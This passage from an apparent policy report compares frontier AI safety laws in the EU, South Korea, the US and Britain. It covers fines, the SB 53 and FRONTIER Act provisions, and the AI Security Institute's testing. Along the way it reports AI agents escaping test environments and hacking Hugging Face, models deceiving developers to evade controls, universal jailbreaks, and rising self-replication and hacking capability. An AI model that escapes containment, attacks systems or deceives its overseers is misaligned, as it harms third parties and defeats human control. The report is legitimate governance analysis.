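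The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for these violations, but that figure is not in the article. The Commission must show intent or negligence, hear the company before fining it, and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

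For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum fine at over €9 billion, which is 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days of sales. A company that thought a few weeks' lead over its competitors was worth more than the fine might decide to risk it. The threat is probably better at getting companies to answer regulators' letters honestly than at stopping a determined developer.

Staffing is a more immediate limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission plans to expand its capacity for testing models, particularly in cybersecurity, but doesn't aim to have this working until 2027.

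### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The agent escapes that both companies disclosed over the summer were an early test of the new powers. By early September, the Commission had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Virkkunen said in October that requests to the developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models in use. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

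OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This somewhat supports the case for binding powers, since what the companies chose to disclose did not satisfy the regulator. On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents of loss of control and AI that improves itself.

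On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officials had asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

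According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May. The reporting duty was already in force, but regulators could not yet impose fines.

### Does the law cover a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply, because it excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. OpenAI has said that the models that attacked the software platform Hugging Face were unreleased.

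In reply, the Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It also told MLex that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some support for this, because the exception it describes for purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk. The research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that an agent operating in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole" merely because its developer meant to keep it in a laboratory.

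Others find this less obvious. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, which focuses on when something goes on sale. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it, said that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exclusion does cover these incidents, he thinks the Act needs updating, because the danger begins as soon as a capability exists, before customers can buy it.

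The Commission's position seems strong for a model that the company later sells, since Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development. It is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. Calling an internal test a form of market placement is a very loose reading of the words, and a court might reject it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, which could take years. Until then, the Act may be least certain to apply to models kept inside a company, where an uncontrollable system would probably first appear.

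Even a clear victory for the Commission might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin noted that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggested that officials could instead require limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem.

### Does the law make Europe less competitive?

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Meta cited legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing to sign the Code. Critics object that compliance takes staff and time that young companies don't have, and that foreign developers may launch late in Europe or not at all. The EU also risks retaliation. The Next Web notes that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google under a different law in July 2026.

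The Commission replies that most developers can build on existing models without excessive burden (European Commission). Under its guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. The safety duties apply to a few companies, most of them American, which have the same duties in Europe as their European competitors.

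The reply is persuasive about start-ups, and the rules for general-purpose models cannot explain why Europe fell behind in frontier AI, since American companies led well before the rules began to apply in August 2025. The reply is less persuasive about late launches. A European hospital or bank gains nothing from equal treatment of developers if it can't buy the best model, and Virkkunen herself lists access for Europeans as a priority. It is hard to establish how much delay the Act causes, because companies also hold back models for commercial reasons, or because of danger or American orders, as with Mythos and Fable.

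The EU has accepted part of the argument that the Act is too burdensome. In November 2025, after consultations revealed problems in applying the Act, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the new enforcement powers did.

The Omnibus postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which cover particular uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the power to enforce them. It also added a ban on nudification apps. Christoph warned in May that the AI Office's staff was already too small for its existing work and that the draft would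 give it more systems to supervise.

The EU delayed rules about harms that people already suffer, such as unfair rejection for a job, but kept to its timetable on catastrophic risks. This was probably because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready while the Code of Practice was, not because the EU judged catastrophic risks to matter more.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated content, sets rules for "high-impact" uses such as health care, and promotes the industry. Most of the law does not concern catastrophe. Sina's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026) reported that further implementing rules, including preferences for AI products in public purchasing, took effect on 21 July.

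The safety duties cover only systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The system must also use the most advanced techniques and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

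| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation that brings extra duties | More than 10^25 operations | At least 10^26 operations, plus other tests |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The science ministry |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| When fines begin | 2 August 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year from January 2026 |

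If a developer neglects its safety duties in South Korea, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. A $20,000 fine would matter little to any company able to pay for 10^26 operations, so the law's force depends on the order itself and on a company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

Korean officials have chosen to spend the first year on guidance instead of punishment. The Korean journalist 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reported that this approach was drawing attention as a model for other countries and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, admired it. AWS has an obvious interest in a gentle law, since it might one day have to obey it. Bordoloi (2026), in *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws*, argued that the Act was a bold first step but could stifle AI development. The safety duties seem unlikely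 to do so, because they cover few systems. The labelling and high-impact rules affect many more businesses, so any real cost to Korean industry would probably come from them.

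## The same view in the United States: state laws and bills in Congress

Many American legislators also want to write developers' duties into law. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier models, but Congress has not. The main dispute in Washington is whether a federal law should add to the states' rules or replace them.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The first serious attempt was State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, protect the weights from theft, and be able to shut the model down completely. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

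The most contested provision banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. The bill did not say how small a risk had to be to count as reasonable, so a developer might have found out only when the state's attorney general sued. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and critics feared it would discourage companies from publishing model weights.

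Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of academics to advise him.

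### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

The academics' report, published in June 2025, recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

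| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same as SB 53 |
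| Ban on unsafe releases | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None of its own |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

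The penalties shrank much more from SB 1047 to SB 53 than the duties did. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $20 million for a first harmful violation, and $60 million for a later one, if the computation for the model cost $200 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold.

Newsom's main argument for vetoing SB 1047 applies almost equally to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and also leaves out small specialised models. But the requirements for covered companies changed. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release, whereas SB 53 lets each company set its own standard and punishes companies that break theirs.

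One of the first public disputes over SB 53 showed how much compliance depends on the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for hacking. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied, Fortune reported. Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to violate.

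The incident rules also have a gap. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped a test and hacked another company without hurting or deceiving anyone would probably fall outside the reporting duty, though regulators would most want to know about this kind of near miss. It is too early to say what the reporting system has caught, because California's first annual summary of incidents, which will be anonymised, is not due until January 2027.

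The law's clearest effect so far has been on federal bills. Members of Congress copied its definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word into both House bills described below.

New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to SB 1047, with a ban on unreasonably risky releases and fines of up to $30 million. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. They kept New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

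### The fight over preemption

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. An attempt to put preemption in that year's defence bill also failed.

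President Trump then tried to do some of this by executive order. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example.

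An executive order cannot preempt a state law, so the task force needs a court to rule the law invalid. One of its arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. This argument would be hard to win against SB 53, which treats Californian and outside companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that imposed most of its costs on farmers in other states. The task force might do better by arguing that SB 53 forces companies to speak. A federal appeals court accepted a version of that argument in 2024 against a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content.

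In March 2026 the White House published a national framework of recommendations for Congress. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. Under the framework, states could keep general laws, including those that protect children. The White House also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

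The case for one national standard is that a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly train another for California, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. Fifty reporting systems would also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accepts a version of this argument for frontier safety. A document from her office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), says that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "can be better implemented at the federal level".

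Opponents of preemption want a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" and would turn the floor into a ceiling. He said states had acted for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

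The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak for the current frontier laws. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a company can mostly handle their different deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The complaint is more reasonable for laws that states have not yet passed. But if Congress limits what states can require, only Congress can change that limit when the technology changes, and it has been much slower than the states so far. The 2025 moratorium failed Steinhauser's test completely because it protected nothing. The 2026 proposals are harder to judge because each would add federal duties in exchange for limiting state laws.

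### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the largest developers would also face audits twice a year.

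In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have displaced some laws without replacing them, such as a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

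Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the safety part. They narrowed its preemption of state laws and strengthened the audits, then introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. In the sponsors' announcement, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it.

Meanwhile in the Senate, the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. They have published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on aides and others close to the talks. In that account, developers would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

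| | Who is covered | Testing | Power to stop a release | Effect on state law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Audits twice a year for the largest | None reported | Bars laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Annual audit for large developers, continuing outside assessment for very large ones | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Bars state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
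| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (Senate talks, September) | The most advanced models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Still in dispute | Government can block unsafe models, and companies can challenge this in court | Overrides state AI laws |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developers. Every developer of a frontier model would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. This private body,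 licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would continuously assess the company's safety measures and could see its unredacted records at any time.

Counting spending as well as revenue improves on SB 53, because a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars but sold very little could train a dangerous model and still fall below California's revenue threshold. The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, since the summary lists loss of control without requiring that anyone be hurt.

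The bill gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power, which works as follows:

1. If the verification organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may provisionally suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order expires after 45 days.
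3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over a full provisional order.

The bill would replace much of the improvisation in the Fable 5 case, when the Commerce Department used export law and, according to Anthropic, did not specify its concern. Every order under it would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. They might still claim to be acting on another ground, such as ordinary export control. They might need to, because a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 would not obviously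 threaten 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The power also covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, where the EU's AI Act is least certain to apply. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

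The bill has some serious weaknesses. A verification organisation has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a company expected its model to be worth $100 billion to the economy, and there was a 5% chance that it would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is:

5% × $1 trillion = $50 billion

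Under a simple reading of the standard, this model would pass. But most people would want a regulator to stop it, especially because the company would keep much of the benefit while strangers bore the risk. Officials could set stricter requirements for frameworks, but the standard still becomes weaker as the promised benefits grow.

The verifiers may also lack independence, since each would work for a company that had chosen it. Auditors and credit-rating agencies have had the same conflict of interest. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

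The new Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If smaller models keep becoming more capable, as seems likely, some powerful models could fall below the threshold. The EU lets its officials designate models below its threshold.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption meets Steinhauser's test better than the June draft's. It bars state duties only in areas where the Act imposes its own, and leaves alone general laws, child protection and rules about how people use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties. But the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets and gives no end date for the preemption, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Audits, larger fines and a federal regulator would replace the 15-day and 72-hour reporting rules for developers. For these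 specific risks, that looks like a good trade if the Under Secretary's office is properly staffed and run by someone who wants it to work.

The Senate talks have not settled who will test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Without that requirement, any power to block unsafe models would depend heavily on what the companies chose to show officials.

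### What Democrats inherit in January

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, announced an appeal to House leaders from members of both parties. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, so the next Congress may consider different terms from those in the July version. Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act, an outline for a SAFE AI Act, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further.

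Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which gives them the power to subpoena witnesses and documents (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

A Democratic majority would not be enough to pass a law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado expects his party to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could also veto the result. In his March framework, he asked for preemption and opposed a new rule-making body, while the FRONTIER Act includes a narrow form of preemption and would create an official with power to write rules. Any federal safety law before 2029 would therefore probably have to include some preemption, and Democrats who reject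 it entirely may have to rely on the states.

Senate Democrats have spent much of the time since the election arguing about committees. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee, a special panel of senators, to coordinate AI policy (Keith (2026), *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Hickenlooper took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader. He asked for a committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted a plan ready on the first day, including outside evaluation of models and perhaps a ban on AI systems that autonomously improve themselves.

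Van Hollen answered four days later with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, a stronger role for existing committees, mandatory independent evaluation, and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also prefers a joint committee, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was founded in 1946.

The choice matters because a select committee may have no power to send bills to the floor. The atomic energy committee had that power, which was very unusual for a joint committee, and it dominated nuclear policy for three decades. Critics came to think it was too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A new AI committee with similar power would have to take it from existing committees, whose chairs rarely give up power willingly. A committee without that power could gather expertise and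 hold hearings, but it might also give senators a reason to put off voting.

Other critics care more about how the Senate does this work than about which committee does it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, fault Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023, when he was majority leader. They think he wasted a chance to lay a sound foundation for policy.

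In December a small bipartisan group in the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), co-founder George Whitesides of California said in a statement that doing nothing and banning AI were not the only choices. A caucus is informal and cannot approve bills, but a federal law would need support from Republicans like its co-founder Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

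## The view that governments should test and learn before they legislate: Britain, Japan and others

Britain and Japan have not put binding safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Their ministers accept that the dangers may be serious, but they think AI changes faster than legislators can write statutes, so an early law may regulate the wrong thing. In their view, a government that can test models itself should first find out what needs regulating, so that it can regulate it better.

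Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made this case to MPs and peers in February 2026, as recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. Under his approach, government experts study models before release and help developers reduce the risks. After release, existing regulators enforce the privacy, equality and online safety laws that already apply to everyone.

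Baroness Lloyd, another minister, gave a further reason in a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026). She said AI has so many uses that the regulators who already know each sector are best placed to judge it there. The government therefore wants to regulate most AI at the point of use. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, added that red tape favours companies that can afford compliance departments. He thought Anthropic's decision to let the government test Mythos showed that developers have commercial reasons to be careful.

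Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool but is much less suited to frontier models, because a hospital cannot see how a developer trained a model or whether it might escape from a test. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also complained that developers can pass liability on to the weaker organisations that buy their systems. So the British approach to frontier models depends mostly on the testing.

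### How Britain's AI Security Institute works

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 to emphasise national security. It is part of a government department and has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, often before release. AISI's staff test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, hack computers or act without supervision, and they try to break the model's safeguards. They tell the developer what they found and share findings with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. The developer then decides what to change and when to release the model.

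AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered two years of this work. The testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But safeguards were increasingly slowing skilled attackers down. For biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

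The same report found that models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These tests are simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result is better evidence about poorly protected companies than about a bank with a good security team.

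With findings like these, ministers don't have to rely on a company's account of its own product. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing. The European Commission, which had a law but could not yet enforce it, was still asking for the model months later. Britain got access through goodwill sooner than the EU did through legislation, which is probably the best evidence for the British approach.

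### What happened when the access stopped

In February Narayan had told the joint committee that AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to redesign the institute, but by September that access was in doubt.

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Two weeks after the release, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according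 to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1. Jones's article appeared on 9 September, when the model was already out, so AISI had to wait at least 32 days, a long delay for testing meant to find problems before release.

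AISI therefore needs the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would be effective against a reluctant developer. It would be less effective if the White House were reluctant, because an American company caught between the two governments might launch late in Britain. Lord Tarassenko worries that a future British government could close the institute overnight, and has proposed a bill to make it an independent body with functions set by statute.

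AISI seems to affect how companies release their models. Lloyd said it had tested more than 30 models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened safeguards because of its findings. She gave no example of a company delaying or cancelling a release. When the committee asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system over risks found before deployment, the main example he could think of was a set of conditions on automated decision-making. If AISI judged a model unsafe and the developer disagreed, British officials could do little beyond trying to persuade the developer.

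Institute officials who depend on a few companies' goodwill for access, and may one day work for those companies, could also become reluctant to embarrass them. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), did not allege that anyone had softened a test result.

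Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it could help set standards for private testing firms and research ways to verify what AI agents have done. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Work of this kind would make the institute useful even when the US government is uncooperative, but ministers would not learn from it what the newest model can do.

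### The American counterpart

CAISI, the equivalent body in the US Commerce Department, was also called a "safety institute" until 2025. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Like AISI, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

CAISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The finding is useful, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

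CAISI is much closer than AISI to officials who can block a model, because it belongs to the department that stopped Fable 5. That gives developers more reason to cooperate with its voluntary testing. CAISI still makes the voluntary agreements with developers, but since June 2026 the NSA director has decided which models count as covered frontier models.

### The British bill that keeps receding

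In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. It said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, that it would seek to introduce them. Ministers put off the bill in 2025, partly to prepare a broader one, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention it. The government instead announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let companies test new products under relaxed rules.

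Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, asked Lloyd why the government had changed its mind. She repeated that AI has many uses and that sector regulators understand their sectors. That is a reason not to have one law for all AI, but it has little to do with the original promise, which concerned only the most powerful models.

Pressure for a bill grew in September. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 14 September the joint committee called for legislation in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its members wanted:

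- obligations that grow with the level of risk and apply at every stage, including design
- prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights
- a single independent regulator that can punish wrongdoing.

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, but it also pointed out that AISI has no statutory power. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

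The AI Security Institute (2026), which tests AI models for the British government, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. The institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities might outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that it was highly uncertain about this (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

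Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for other countries to discuss. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to turn the principles into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

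The budget had already put another £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The binding law in Burnham's package is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is mainly about defending against attacks, and it would not place new duties on a company just for building a model capable of carrying one out.

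Britain has a sensible reason to negotiate with other countries first, since most of the companies Burnham is worried about are American. But it could pass a law on access and incident reporting while it negotiates, and the law and the negotiations would probably help each other. The delay is also getting harder to justify by the government's own reasoning. Ministers said they would learn first and legislate afterwards. Their institute has now told them that control may be falling behind, and they haven't said what finding would make them act.

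### Japan's law without penalties, and India's guidelines

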